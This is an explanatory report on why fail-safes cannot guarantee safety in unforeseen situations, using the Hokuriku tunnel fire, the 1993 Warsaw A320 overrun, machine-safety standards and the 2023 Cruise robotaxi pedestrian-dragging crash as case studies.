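# Why robot safety is hard to guarantee: fail-safes and unforeseen situations

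## What a fail-safe does and what it assumes

A fail-safe is a design feature that puts a machine into a state where it can do little or no harm when a fault or danger arises. Lifts, presses, trains, factory robots and self-driving cars have them. The idea is much older than robotics, and the older examples make it easiest to see why some fail-safes work against almost anything while others fail the first time something unplanned happens.

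The railway air brake is a fail-safe that works. In the simplest kind of air brake, the driver sends compressed air down a pipe to a cylinder on each car, and the air pushes the brakes on. If the pipe splits, the air escapes and the train has no brakes. In George Westinghouse's system, which goes back to an 1869 patent, pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off instead. When that pressure drops, compressed air from a tank on each car flows into the cylinder and pushes the brakes on. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe, so the brakes also go on if a hose bursts or a coupling snaps and the train separates.

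The designers of this brake never had to list the ways a train can come apart, because all of them let the air out and stopping is the right response to each. The British Parliament wrote the principle into law in the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, which let the Board of Trade order companies to fit a brake that was "self-applying in the event of any failure in the continuity of its action", a requirement that covered failures nobody had listed. Peacock (1968) remarked in *Fail-safe provisions in braking and application to A.P.T* that the fail-safe quality of railway brakes had "never been precisely defined", so engineers had worked without a precise definition for most of a century.

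The brake comes on after any failure that lowers the pressure in the pipe, but not after one that keeps the pressure up. On one early express, staff closed a valve in the pipe at the end of the fourth car while shunting and forgot to reopen it. The driver could no longer brake the cars beyond the valve, and the train overran its station.

The brake also depends on the assumption that a stopped train is safe. Nakao's case study *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel* describes an accident in Japan on 6 November 1972 in which that assumption was false. A dining car caught fire on a night express inside a tunnel nearly 14 kilometres long. Japanese National Railways instructed its crews to make an emergency stop after a fire, in a tunnel of any length. The brakes worked as intended, and the crew stopped the train within about three minutes of the first report, but they could not put the fire out. While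 they were still uncoupling cars, the power failed, leaving about 760 passengers in the dark and the smoke. Thirty people died of carbon monoxide poisoning and 714 were injured. Three years earlier, the driver of another burning night express had kept going until the train was out of the same tunnel, and no one was hurt.

Nakao's *Multiple train collision at Mikawashima* explains the origin of the rule that stopped the train. In 1951, 106 people died in a burning train whose doors the crew could not open, and trains were then fitted with emergency door handles. In 1962, after a minor collision at Mikawashima in Tokyo, passengers used those handles to climb down on to the neighbouring track, where another train ran into them. The accident killed 160 people. The railway then replaced its old policy, "do not stop trains unless absolutely necessary", with one of stopping trains as soon as any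 accident happened. Ten years later, a burning train stopped inside a tunnel because of the new policy. The door handles and the stopping policy were both sensible remedies, but each was wrong for a situation its designers did not have in mind.

After 1972 the railway told drivers to take a burning train out of the tunnel. Similarly, under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1303/2014* (2014), a driver who has an incident in a tunnel drives out or continues to the next evacuation and rescue point. This too assumes that a train on fire can still run. A European standard published in Slovenia by SIST (2012) sets requirements for that ability, but according to its scope, no practicable requirement gives complete assurance for some fires.

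### Detection, evaluation and response

Engineers usually divide a protective function into three steps. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call them detection, evaluation and reaction in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*; this report calls the third "response". In a robot cell, a light curtain (a row of light beams across the opening) detects that something has crossed it. A safety controller evaluates the signal and determines that the robot must stop, and a pair of heavy switches responds by cutting the power to the motors. In the air brake, the drop in pressure performs all three steps.

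Before building such a chain, the designer has to write down what it is for. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide by the German Social Accident Insurance to the main standard for machine controls, lists the items this specification must contain, each describing a situation in advance. These include the event that triggers the function, the reaction that leads to the safe state, the time allowed for that reaction, and what the machine does if it loses energy. If two protective functions could trigger conflicting reactions at once, the designer must also specify which has priority.

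The three links give a simple bound on the chance of harm. Suppose a dangerous situation has arisen. Let $D$ be the event that the machine does not detect it, $E$ the event that it decides wrongly, and $R$ the event that the response fails to prevent harm. Harm requires at least one of the three, so

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(D) + P(E) + P(R),$$

where all the probabilities are for that dangerous situation. If each link fails once in a thousand such situations, harm follows in at most three in a thousand. The links need not be independent. Fog may blind a camera and also lead the software astray, but such overlap only makes the true figure smaller than the sum.

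The bound holds only if $R$ includes cases where the response works perfectly but is the wrong thing to do. For a fire in the Hokuriku Tunnel, $P(R)$ was high however good the brakes were, because stopping was the wrong response, and a faster alarm would only have stopped the train sooner.

### Safe states and ways of stopping

A machine's safe state is the condition that a protective function is meant to bring it to. A passive safe state lasts without power or computation. For example, a robot arm with its brakes on stays in place if the factory loses power. An active safe state needs continuous control. Examples are a hovering drone and a standing two-legged robot, which falls if someone cuts its power. Ding and colleagues call stopping "unconditionally safe" for machines with a passive safe state. That is fair about the machine's own motion, but it leaves out the surroundings, as the tunnel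 fire shows, and the task. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that interrupting an industrial robot midway through an action can create new risks.

Machine safety has three standard ways of stopping, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a robot maker's manual, defines as follows:

| Stop category | What happens | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power at once | Passive |
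| 1 | The machine stops under control, then loses power | Passive |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | Active |

A category 0 stop relies least on the machine, since it needs no working motor or software, but engineers can't control how the motion ends. Category 1 usually stops the machine more gently but depends on the controller until the machine is still, while category 2 depends on it for as long as the stop lasts. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, categories 0 and 1 may be used to shut a machine down when there is danger, but category 2 may not.

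Road vehicles have a looser version of the safe state. The International Organization for Standardization's standard on automated driving (ISO, 2022) defines a minimal-risk condition as a state that reduces the risk when a vehicle cannot complete its trip. The usual example is stopping at the roadside. The definition rightly refers to reducing risk, not eliminating it, because a car stopped beside a motorway is in less danger than one that keeps driving when it cannot sense the road, but passing traffic could still hit it.

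The same standard defines the operational design domain, or operating domain, as the specific conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to function. These can include places, hours, weather, and the vehicle's speed or sensor range. For example, a company may approve its cars for use in one city, below a certain speed, when there is no snow. If the car leaves those conditions, or ice covers a sensor, either a driver takes over or the vehicle has to reach its minimal-risk condition. This protection, too, depends on a person or a system first detecting the change.

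### What a performance level counts

Machine builders rate the reliability of the chain with a performance level, a grade from a to e for each safety function. The grade is based on the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines a dangerous failure as one that prevents the function from operating when required or makes it less likely to operate. According to IDEC, a maker of control equipment, level a corresponds to between one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and one per 10,000 hours. Level e, the strictest, requires less than one per ten million hours.

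Engineers calculate the rate from how long each component lasts before it fails dangerously. They then adjust for duplicate channels, the share of failures that self-tests catch, and single causes that could disable both channels at once. The rates of the links add up, as in the bound above. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency stop with 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours in detection, 5.0 in evaluation and 1.45 in response. The total is about 7.35 per billion hours, or one failure in roughly 15,500 years of continuous running.

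That number is impressive, and useful for a factory emergency stop, but it counts only component faults, such as switches that weld shut and circuits that die. It doesn't cover situations missing from the specification, because no component has failed in them. The brakes in the Hokuriku Tunnel, for example, could have had a failure rate of zero. The definition that IDEC quotes also shows this limit, since it describes a performance level as the ability to perform a safety function "under foreseeable conditions".

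According to DGUV, the machine-control standard now requires designers to review the specification before they start on the control system, and to plan how to avoid mistakes in it. People carry out this check, and the rate does not account for whether it succeeds. The standard also has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. ISO (2026) has since issued a technical report on a more precise way to calculate the rate, but it does not change what the rate counts.

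### Harm without a fault

The car industry ran into this limit early and gave the two problems separate names. Functional safety is protection against harm from faults in components and software. Safety of the intended functionality is protection against harm from a fault-free system in a situation it was not designed for. ISO explains that its older series of standards on functional safety, ISO 26262, assumes the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. The newer standard, ISO 21448, covers cases where the intended function itself may be unsafe.

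One of its examples is an uncommon road sign. If no engineer put the sign into the specification, the car cannot process it properly, even though every part of the car works. In another, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for the vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The usual remedies for faults do little to prevent such errors. itemis, a software firm, observes that a second camera of the same type duplicates the weakness of the first. The second camera is a good backup if the first one breaks, but it hardly helps with a scene that neither can make out.

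ISO 21448 classifies situations as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. A known unsafe situation calls for a countermeasure, such as a redesign or a restriction on where the vehicle may drive, and tests that the countermeasure works. Unknown unsafe situations are harder to deal with. Ansys, which sells simulation software, describes the aim as finding them so that they become known. Nobody can give a current example of one, because identifying it would make it known. After an accident, it is also too easy to call a situation unforeseen. Before the Hokuriku fire, for example, Nakao records that the local fire department had repeatedly warned the railway about fire safety in the tunnel.

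### Lists, classes and guarantees

A machine's sensors and rules cover the situations that somebody described. The conditions that make up a situation (rain, low sun, a missing lane marking, a person lying down instead of standing) combine in more ways than anyone can list. Twenty conditions that are each either present or absent give $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing one combination a minute without stopping would take about two years. With thirty conditions it would take about two thousand years, and nobody knows whether thirty is enough. A guarantee against harm therefore needs either a complete description of the situations the machine can meet, or a response that is safe in all of them and doesn't require the machine to recognise which one it is in.

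The standards require less than a guarantee of safety. ISO asks for the absence of "unreasonable risk", which a machine can achieve even if some situations remain uncovered. The argument concerns what anyone can promise about robots, and it does not show that they are dangerous.

Competent engineers do not need to list every combination of conditions, because they design for classes of situation, and one class can include millions of combinations. A light curtain stops the robot whether an arm, a broom or a cat breaks the beam, so its designers did not have to foresee each object. In ISO's vocabulary, a "use case" likewise typically describes its scenarios in the abstract, without listing them all in detail. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have about a million combinations, but if trouble arises only from pairs of conditions, that figure greatly exaggerates the testing needed, because eight well-chosen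 tests are enough to try every pair of values.

The reply is right about how engineers work, and the air brake is its best example, but engineers still have to show that their tests or classes cover enough. The eight tests are enough only if no danger needs three conditions at once, and the tests themselves cannot establish that. Covering situations by class requires more. The classes together must include every dangerous situation, even those that nobody imagined. The machine must be able to tell from its sensors that its situation belongs to one of the classes, and ISO describes what a vehicle perceives as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection" of the real scene. The response must also be safe for every situation in the class. For example, "fire on a train" seemed to be a single class until 1972, when it turned out to contain two that required opposite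 responses.

A fence around a factory robot makes a fail-safe much easier to design. With people outside and a switch on the gate, engineers can describe nearly everything that might happen inside, and cutting the power is a suitable response to almost all of it. For a machine that has to work among people, an operating domain sets similar limits on paper. But written limits don't physically keep anything out, and even a small, sunny city has much more to describe than a fenced area.

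## The Airbus that did not register its own landing, Warsaw 1993

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, landed in Warsaw with a tailwind well above the aircraft's written limit for landing. For the first nine seconds on the runway, it had no spoilers, reverse thrust or wheel brakes, because it did not yet meet the criteria for having landed in the rules that control them. It ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment.

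*Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) reconstructs the landing. A cold front was crossing the airport, and two earlier aircraft had reported windshear, a sharp change of wind over a short distance. The crew added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed, in case the wind suddenly dropped. The control tower reported a moderate wind from the front right, but by then the wind had shifted behind the aircraft. At touchdown the tailwind was 18 knots, above the limit of 10. Heavy rain had left up to several millimetres of water on the runway.

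The impact killed the training captain in the right-hand seat, and fire broke out. One passenger, probably too badly hurt to get up, died in the smoke. The other 63 passengers got out, many helping each other. Fifty-one people had serious injuries.

### The conditions for braking

The A320 has three ways to slow down on a runway. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wings and destroy their lift, which presses the wheels on to the runway. Reverse thrust turns part of the engines' airflow forwards. The third is the wheel brakes. The commission gives the conditions for each:

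| Device | What the aircraft had to sense |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | At least 6,300 kg of load on each of the two main landing gear legs, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both |
| Reverse thrust | At least 6,300 kg of load on each main leg |
| Wheel brakes (normal mode) | A wheel speed on both main legs above 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates |

The pilots could not override the first two rules, even in an emergency. The system contained no machine learning. The investigators found the aircraft serviceable, and its computers worked as their designers had specified.

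### From touchdown to the embankment

The flight recorder allows a reconstruction almost second by second:

| Seconds after first contact | Metres from start of runway | Ground speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | 170 | Right main wheels touch, with the aircraft leaning 3.2° to the right |
| 3 | 1,028 | 164 | Nose wheel touches |
| 4 | 1,113 | 164 | Pilots select full reverse thrust, without effect |
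| 9 | 1,525 | 154 | Left leg compresses; spoilers and reversers unlock |
| 11 | 1,680 | 148 | Spoilers fully open |
| 13 | 1,830 | 136 | Wheel brakes start to work |
| 14 | 1,900 | 132 | Engines reach full reverse thrust |
| 31 | 2,800 | 72 | Runway ends |
| 34 | 2,890 | 58 | Aircraft hits the embankment |

In the first nine seconds the aircraft used up 755 metres of runway and lost only 16 knots.

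The load condition was false because the left leg had not compressed. The pilot had lowered the right wing to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched first and the right leg compressed at once. The contact gave the crew the impression that the wheels on both sides were on the ground. The pilot pressed the brakes, felt no braking and asked the other captain to help.

The lean accounts for only part of the delay, since the aircraft was almost level after three seconds. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated how much of the weight the wings were still carrying. Leyman knew the equipment well, having been responsible for A320 landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, according to the University of Bielefeld. When the nose wheel touched, the airspeed was 149 knots and the wings were still lifting 49.5 of the aircraft's 58.8 tonnes. That left

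$$58.8 - 49.5 = 9.3 \text{ tonnes}$$

on the wheels, while the rule needed $2 \times 6.3 = 12.6$ tonnes on the main legs. However the aircraft had stood on its wheels, the condition could not have been true at that speed. Leyman calculated that even a perfectly level landing would have meant a delay of about four seconds.

This is somewhat circular, because the spoilers reduce the wings' lift and put the weight on the wheels, but they could not open until the weight was already there.

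The designers had provided wheel speed as an alternative condition, which should have covered a light touchdown. On a dry runway, a wheel that touches down at 170 knots spins past 72 knots almost immediately. In Warsaw the tyres aquaplaned, sliding on a film of water without gripping, and three of the four main tyres had worn treads. According to Leyman, the wheels on the runway therefore never got up to speed. The wheel brakes failed to respond for the same reason.

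The aircraft's high speed undermined both ways of detecting a landing, load and wheel speed, although the two seem independent. Its wings kept lifting, so the tyres pressed only lightly on the water and slid. Speed also lengthens the distance an aircraft needs to stop, so the rule delayed the brakes longest in the kind of landing that needed them most.

### What the lock protects against

Removing the lock would be a bad idea, because spoilers that opened fully just above the runway would drop the aircraft onto it, and reverse thrust at altitude can be worse. *Boeing 767-300ER*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the loss of Lauda Air flight 004 on 26 May 1991. About 15 minutes after the aircraft left Bangkok, at roughly 25,000 feet, the reverser on its left engine opened without a command from the pilots. The redirected air disrupted the flow over the left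 wing, which lost a quarter of its lift in the investigators' simulation. The aircraft went out of control and broke up, killing all 223 people on board. Wind-tunnel results suggested that the pilots could have recovered only by applying full opposite controls within four to six seconds.

The Boeing did have a lock that depended on whether it was on the ground. In flight, this lock kept a valve closed, which cut off hydraulic pressure to the reverser. A second valve was supposed to stay in the "stow" position, so that any pressure that got through would push the reverser shut. But Boeing had also added a protective function that opened the first valve in flight if part of the reverser moved out of place, to push it back. Investigators think this function had probably opened the valve on flight 004, which left only the second valve. They never found out why it failed. The wires for both valves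 ran in the same bundles, so a single electrical fault may have affected both.

Until then the industry had believed that pilots could manage a reverser opening at height. They had reported more than 100 such events without a severe loss of control, and the 767 had passed a flight test with a reverser open, at 220 knots with the engine idling. But the engines on newer aircraft such as the 767 sat closer to the front edge of the wing, and nobody had tested an open reverser at high speed and high power with the engines in that position.

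The A320's rule predates the Lauda crash. Airbus built the Warsaw aircraft in 1990, and US regulations had required some safeguard against accidental reverse thrust since 1959. But the Lauda crash shows why reverse thrust should be available only when there is strong evidence that the aircraft is on the ground, and the same requirement delayed the braking in Warsaw.

### Missed landings and false landings

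A rule that detects landings can go wrong in two ways:

| Error | Consequence | Accident that shows the danger | If the rule accepts weaker evidence of a landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed landing: the aircraft is on the runway, but the conditions are false | Spoilers and reverse thrust stay locked | Warsaw, 1993 | Less likely |
| False landing: the aircraft is in the air, but the conditions are true | Spoilers or reverse thrust can operate in flight | Lauda Air, 1991 (through a different fault) | More likely |

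Let $X$ be the load on the less heavily loaded landing-gear leg and $\theta$ the threshold for registering a landing. Lowering $\theta$ reduces the chance of missing a real landing, $P(X < \theta \mid \text{landed})$, but raises the chance of registering a false one, $P(X \ge \theta \mid \text{flying})$. If some real landings put less load on that leg than some bounces do, no value of $\theta$ eliminates both errors. The choice hardly matters high in the air, where the wheels carry no load. The difficult cases occur within a few metres of the runway, where an aircraft can press on its wheels for an instant and then be flying again.

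The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the pilots. An override would have helped in Warsaw, where the crew correctly believed they had landed, but it would also let a mistaken crew deploy the spoilers or reversers in the air.

The authorities ended up requiring a different change, a function that partly opens the spoilers when only one main leg has compressed. The French aviation authority's order, DGAC's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996), gave operators of the A320 and the longer A321 twelve months to switch it on. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1997) proposed the same for American aircraft, at an estimated cost of $1,020 each. In one version, the spoilers rise 10 degrees instead of the full 50 once the pilots have also selected reverse thrust. Losing some lift helps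 the second leg settle, which then meets the original condition.

This is better than just lowering the threshold, because weaker evidence of a landing triggers only a weaker response. If the system registered a landing by mistake, the aircraft would lose only part of its lift, not most of it. The two orders also did not change the stricter rule for reverse thrust.

The change might not have saved flight 2904. The pilots selected reverse thrust four seconds after touchdown, so the spoilers could have started to open about five seconds earlier than they did. The aircraft covered 412 metres in those five seconds. By the commission's calculations, it needed another 310 to 440 metres of runway to stop, depending on how well the tyres gripped. Partial spoilers would also have taken a moment to work, so it would have been close.

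The other error, treating the plane as landed too early, also remained possible. In *A320 Auto Brake activation*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, one contributor reports that newer A320s partially open the spoilers when one wheel is down and the engines are at idle, even if the pilot has not selected reverse. The same contributor worried that in a strong crosswind the automatic brakes might then come on while the other wheels were still in the air.

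Boeing's aircraft show what can happen when engineers make the opposite trade-off. After the Lauda crash, the FAA ordered a third lock on the reversers of most Boeing models. On 29 December 2010, an American Airlines Boeing 757 landed in light snow at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun, American Airlines Flight 2253* (2012) found that the landing signal switched back to "air" for half a second just after touchdown. Such flickers are common and usually harmless, but this one came just as the reversers started to open, and the third lock jammed them partway. They did not deploy until about 18 seconds after touchdown, and the aircraft stopped in deep snow some 220 metres past the runway. Nobody was hurt. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the investigators' finding that nobody had identified this possibility before.

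The lock was only one cause of that overrun. A defective clutch had also kept the spoilers from opening automatically, and the pilots, busy with the reversers, did not notice and open them by hand. Boeing calculated that if the spoilers had opened promptly, the aircraft would have stopped with about 550 metres to spare, even with the reversers deploying late.

### The crew, the wind report and the rule

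The commission blamed the Warsaw accident mainly on "incorrect decisions and actions of the flight crew" after the windshear warning, rather than on the braking rules. It concluded that the aircraft's design had affected those actions, as had an operating manual that gave too little information on how much more runway a fast landing needs.

The case against the crew is strong. Their displays showed the tailwind and they discussed the changing wind, but they did not act on it. They descended through 50 feet at 159 knots, though the normal approach speed for their weight was 130. They first touched down more than a quarter of the way along the runway. The commission found that breaking off the landing was justified and still possible.

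Wind reporting explains less of the accident. The tower had delayed data, and the airport's recorded broadcast included a forecast of no significant change. Better reports might have led the crew to expect a tailwind, but their instruments already showed the correct figure.

Leyman tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time and calculating where the aircraft would have stopped. The runway was 2,800 metres long.

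| Single change | Stopping point, metres from start of runway |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 |
| Tailwind at the 10-knot limit | 2,955 |
| Normal wet-runway grip | 2,910 |
| No delay in braking | 2,745 |
| Airspeed no more than 20 knots above normal | 2,700 |

Either of the last two changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway. The factors were also more closely connected than the figures show, because with normal grip the wheels would have spun up and released the spoilers early. Leyman puts the stopping point in that case at about 2,350 metres. He concluded that it was "not profitable to try to isolate a single item".

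That seems right, and the crew's mistakes don't make the rule adequate. Pilots sometimes land too fast, and a braking system should allow for it. *Research of Auto-extension Logic of Ground Spoiler in Civil Aircraft* (Xiao, 2012) compared the spoiler rules of seven airliners and concluded that well-designed logic makes an aircraft more tolerant of handling errors.

The A320's rule left little margin for extra speed. Leyman estimated that it worked in a level landing at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual let pilots add 15 knots for windshear, which left a margin of 8 knots. Lufthansa's let them add 20, which left only 3, in wind that was gusting by about 5 knots either way. The crew of flight 2904 were 29 knots over the normal approach speed, but a crew that kept to Lufthansa's limit could have come close to the same delay.

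## The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath, 2023

Thirty years after the protective logic in Warsaw held back a needed response, the software of a driverless taxi in San Francisco carried out a response that the situation made dangerous. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the taxi, which ran over her and stopped. The taxi then pulled over to clear the road and dragged her about 6 metres (20 feet). She survived with severe injuries.

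The taxi, which had no passengers, belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM) that had been charging for driverless rides in San Francisco since June 2022. The most detailed account of the crash is a technical report by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise (2024) commissioned the report and published it with many passages blacked out, alongside a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

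### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both accelerated towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a woman began to cross there against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

The times below are Exponent's. The first two speeds come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) by Philip Koopman, who researches the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University. He took them from Exponent's graphs.

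| Seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi hit her | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Pedestrian steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Software commands the robotaxi to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | Front bumper hits her |
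| 0.23 | – | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | Robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | Robotaxi starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | – | Software registers a wheel problem and begins a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | Robotaxi stops for good |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the car "braked aggressively" before the impact. The car had slowed by only half a mile per hour by then, and most of the hard braking came afterwards.

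Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, which was when she landed in its lane. Software that waited for a person to appear in front of the car would therefore have had to brake immediately. Koopman criticizes what the software did before she landed there. It was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and almost two seconds before they collided, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it compared those paths only with the robotaxi's own route and did not consider that the Nissan might hit the woman.

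Exponent's published figures suggest that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had braked when the Nissan hit her. The robotaxi covered about 23 metres in the next 2.9 seconds and needed about 6.5 metres to stop. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the robotaxi's collision with her might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's.

### How the software chose the wrong stop

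The software had been tracking the woman for 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her. After that it recognised her only intermittently, and it last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi struck her. It still detected something in the road ahead, so it braked, and it registered the collision.

The software got the pedestrian's position wrong. To locate an impact, it used the positions of the objects it had been tracking just beforehand. By then she was so close that the car's lidars, which measure distances with laser light, could detect only one leg, bent up and out towards the next lane. Her tracked position did not match her real one, so the software recorded a side impact.

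This error mattered because Cruise's software graded collisions by the kind of object and the place of impact. In case it could not identify what the car had hit, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a person, so losing the label "pedestrian" did not affect what the car did next. It had no similarly cautious default for an uncertain position. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the side impact led to what Cruise called an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road.

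Even with the impact wrongly located, the car should not have moved, because it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. The car would probably have stayed still if the software had located the impact correctly or the map had been right. The map error affected any car that stopped there, so at that spot the only protection left was locating the impact correctly.

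The car's response worked as designed. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, while remote staff in Arizona were still connecting to it. They were watching within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. One of them later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps". A camera on the left side of the car showed the woman's lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

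The car stopped dragging the woman because of a software check meant for a different problem. Her body held the car back, and one rear wheel began turning at a different speed from the other three. The software treated this as a loss of driving ability and stopped the car over the next three seconds. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet. Under Cruise's programming, it could otherwise have kept going for as much as 100 feet, or a whole block, to find a place to stop. The wheel check was not designed to detect people under the car, and it might not have triggered if her body had been in a slightly different position.

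Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. As in Warsaw, the parts worked, so in the car industry's terms this was a failure in the safety of the intended functionality.

### Why the car was designed to pull over

Pulling over is the standard way for an automated vehicle to reach a minimal-risk condition. A car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit from behind, and it blocks other vehicles, including ambulances. If another driver clips the car's mirror, the car should move out of the lane. Cruise wrote that its cars pulled over after many kinds of collision and stayed where they were after others.

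Cruise's cars had repeatedly stopped in traffic and obstructed emergency crews, and the city had complained. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged designers to make the cars clear the road quickly after a collision.

Pulling over after a collision is safe only if nobody is under the car or caught on it. Cruise's designers had partly allowed for this danger, since their software was supposed to make an emergency stop after hitting a person head-on. In effect, they used the place of impact to decide whether moving was safe. That works for most collisions, because a person who touches the side of a car usually ends up beside it. It fails if the software gets the place wrong, which is most likely when the person is low and close to the car, where the sensors detect least and a pull-over is most dangerous.

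In the tunnel fire in Japan, by contrast, stopping was dangerous and moving would have been safe. A rule that a vehicle must always stop, or always clear the road, would have failed in one of the two cases.

### What staying put would have cost

Cruise could have made the car wait after hitting a pedestrian until a person had checked the scene remotely and confirmed that it could move. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists this among the precautions that could have avoided the dragging entirely.

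Suppose Cruise required such a wait after every collision, each wait lasted two minutes, nobody could get past, and another vehicle arrived every ten seconds. Twelve drivers would lose up to two minutes each, or up to 24 minutes in total. Cruise estimated that its software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. If its cars had a collision of some kind every 50,000 miles, a figure chosen only for illustration, there would be 200 to 2,000 collisions for each one that risked serious injury. Preventing one of those would delay other drivers by roughly 80 to 800 hours in total, which seems reasonable. Cruise could have reduced the delay by requiring the wait only after collisions with something other than a vehicle.

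Waiting also carries some danger. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* describes stopping as a minor nuisance in the vast majority of cases, but gives an example of a Cruise car that was rear-ended after braking hard for a bag blowing in the wind. The risk is lower here because a car that waits after a collision has already stopped, so it won't surprise the driver behind by braking. On the figures above, waiting would do more harm than good only if it led to a similarly serious injury more than once in every 200 to 2,000 waits. That is unlikely on a city street with a 25 mph limit and the car's hazard lights on, but it might not be on a dark motorway, so Cruise would have needed a different rule there.

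Before the dragging became public, Jalopnik's *Cruise Taxi Runs Over, Pins Woman Hit By Other Car* argued that stopping in place was a poor response for a car on top of a person. But firefighters asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car where it was, and then lifted it off the woman. Rescuers can choose how to free someone trapped under a car only if it doesn't move by itself.

### Whether a careful driver would have stayed put

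A human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Exponent assumed a driver would need 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, a total of at least 3.1 seconds. The Nissan hit her only 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Exponent accepted that some drivers would have reacted to the first collision, so a few might have hit her at a lower speed.

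The robotaxi compares much worse with a human driver after the first stop. Exponent wrote that an alert and attentive driver would have noticed an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Koopman also told Michigan Public (2023) that most drivers would find out where the pedestrian was before moving the car. Their agreement carries some weight because Exponent was working for Cruise and took a more favourable view of the first impact than Koopman did.

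However, neither offers data on what drivers do after running someone over. Exponent cites studies of reaction times, but none of behaviour after a collision. Some drivers panic, and one who realised that the car was on top of someone might move it to try to free her. The Nissan's driver fled. The claim is convincing as a standard for careful drivers, and it is sensible to hold a robotaxi to that standard, but the claim does not establish how often people meet it.

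A careful driver would have seen the woman fall in front of the car, felt the wheel go over something, and then lost sight of her. Not knowing where she was would have been reason enough to stay still, even without seeing her under the car. The software had similar evidence. It had tracked a pedestrian a few metres away, lost her, and then registered a collision with something it treated as a person.

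Koopman recommends that a vehicle stay still after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be underneath. This is easier than detecting a trapped person, since the software only has to recognize that someone nearby is unaccounted for. Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel's investigators that it was "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a crash. They may have been right, but under Koopman's rule the car would have stayed still because it had lost track of the pedestrian. Software in a busy city probably often loses sight of pedestrians, and stopping every time would make a robotaxi useless. Limiting the rule to the moments after a collision avoids most of these stops.

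### The recall and the end of the service

The day after the crash, Vogt reportedly called it an extremely rare "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer decided not to ground the fleet. Cruise later estimated that such a crash would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, but its cars had driven only a little over five million miles in total. The chance of at least one such crash in five million miles was about 5% if the true rate was one per 100 million miles, and about 39% if it was one per 10 million. One crash is not enough to determine the rate, but it is stronger evidence for the higher rate than for the lower one.

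On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The recall report does not explain how the new software determines when the car should remain stationary. It gives one example of the defect, a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The update may cover other cases, such as a cyclist whose clothing catches on the side of the car, but preventing a repeat of the known crash does not show that it does.

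By then Cruise had already stopped its driverless service, largely because of how it had reported the crash. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging on the morning of 3 October, before the company met regulators. Staff did not mention it in those meetings because they expected a video to show it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company paused its driverless cars everywhere two days later.

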